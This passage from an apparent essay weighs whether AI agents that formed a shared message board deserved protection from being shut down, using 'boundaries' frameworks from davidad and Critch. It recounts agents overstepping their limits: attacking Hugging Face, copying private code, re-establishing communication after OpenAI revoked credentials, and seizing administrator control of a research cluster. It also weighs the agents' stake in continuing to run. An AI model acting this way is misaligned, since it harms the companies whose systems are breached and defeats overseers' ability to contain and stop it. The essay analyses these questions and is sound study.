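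The group has a better claim. Its members backed up notes on the board and warned one another when sandboxes were restarting. Later agents, who found the board after 13 July, adopted the practice of signing messages, so the group's customs outlasted many of its members. But OpenAI had launched every member, and the group could not have replaced them if OpenAI had stopped launching more. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on (2022)* sets a stricter standard, under which living systems differ from machines because they continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries. Making a new message board after OpenAI erased the old one was a single repair, far short of continual regeneration.

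Someone who thinks that only moral patients have protection can ignore most of the argument about boundaries. In all three rows of the right-hand column, OpenAI may end the runs unless there is good evidence that the agents have interests, and the evidence for and against this is weak. Even strong evidence that they do might not change the conclusion, because davidad accepts ending a running copy on the grounds that the weights remain, and OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage. It also kept most of the transcripts, so someone could in principle resume many of the agents close to where they stopped.

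The view in the right-hand column has a gap in how it protects the victim, because Hugging Face is a company and not a moral patient. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes the August 2023 version of davidad's plan, in which an AI system's plans must not violate "the natural boundaries of humans". Copying a company's private code crosses no human's boundary, at least not directly. A guard with only this rule would have been free to stop the attack but would have had little reason to. davidad was later willing to include institutions to some degree, which would give the guard more reason to act.

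In the left-hand column, the argument about boundaries decides the verdict only under a strict rule. Someone who thinks that an attacker's resistance is only a reason against stopping it, or that attackers lose protection from their victims, will allow the shutdown in every row. Under the strict rule, a guard may take only steps that cross no agent's boundary, and the incident gives some idea of how well these work. In early July OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points it knew about and cleared the board, but agents were communicating again within days. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, which ended the attack on its systems. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems and had administrator control of a research cluster by 19 July.

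Cutting off all outgoing traffic and closing the package store might have been enough without ending the runs, since an agent that can send nothing out of its sandbox can do little harm. OpenAI did all three at almost the same time, so nobody can tell from this case which were necessary.

It also matters who stops the agents. On the view that the boundary is the modeller's choice, OpenAI could treat the agents as part of its own cluster and end their runs as an internal matter. If Hugging Face had found a way into OpenAI's machines and killed the agents from there, it could not have called that an internal matter, though the agents would have ended in the same way.

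### The points in dispute

The agents' records could partly settle the disagreement about condition (d). Investigators could check whether agents that used the board ran longer than agents with the same model and budget that never found it. They could also check whether the board would have survived without the agents that backed up its contents. The results would show whether these agents met the condition, but not whether a protected system has to meet it. The patient under anaesthetic is strong evidence that it doesn't. Defenders of the condition could reply with the biologists' version, which protects the patient but excludes every present AI agent. If that version were adopted, every entry in the left-hand column would become permission to stop the attackers.

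Settling the dispute over moral status takes an argument more than evidence. Anyone who wants to protect systems without interests has to explain who is wronged when they are overridden. Critch guesses that living systems in colonies tend to develop protocols for respecting boundaries. A proof of this would be a start, because it would give parties with nothing else in common a reason to adopt the rule, but it would support protection only for parties that can follow a protocol. Some of the agents did follow one: they waited when another agent asked them to hold, and one dropped a plan to email a stranger because another had vetoed it. But they followed no protocol towards Hugging Face. Better evidence about consciousness would help to decide whether the agents are moral patients, but it can't show that only moral patients deserve protection.

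Whether attacking others forfeits protection depends on who counts as the attacker, so the choice among the four boundaries matters most here. About 500 of the agents that used the board never joined the attack. If each agent is responsible only for itself, they kept their protection, as did any agent that read the board and left. If the group is responsible as a whole, they lost it. If the model is responsible, everyone's copies of GPT-5.6 Sol lost it too, including those the investigators were using, which hardly anyone would accept. OpenAI's shutdown in late July covered every run of the research model and its relatives that the company could find, whatever the run was doing. The broad reading, with forfeiture judged agent by agent, would therefore have allowed the company to stop the 700 but required a separate reason for stopping the others.

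OpenAI also had a precautionary reason to end the runs. The same training had shaped all these agents, and more than 90 per cent of those on the board had joined the attack when they had the chance, so OpenAI had grounds to expect that other runs would do the same. But this reason would apply equally to agents that had done nothing. The transcripts show who joined, who refused and who gave way under pressure, which are most of the facts that forfeiture depends on. The missing fact is whether ending the runs was necessary to stop the attack. OpenAI could find out by running the test again in a copy of the same environment and cutting only the network and the shared store.
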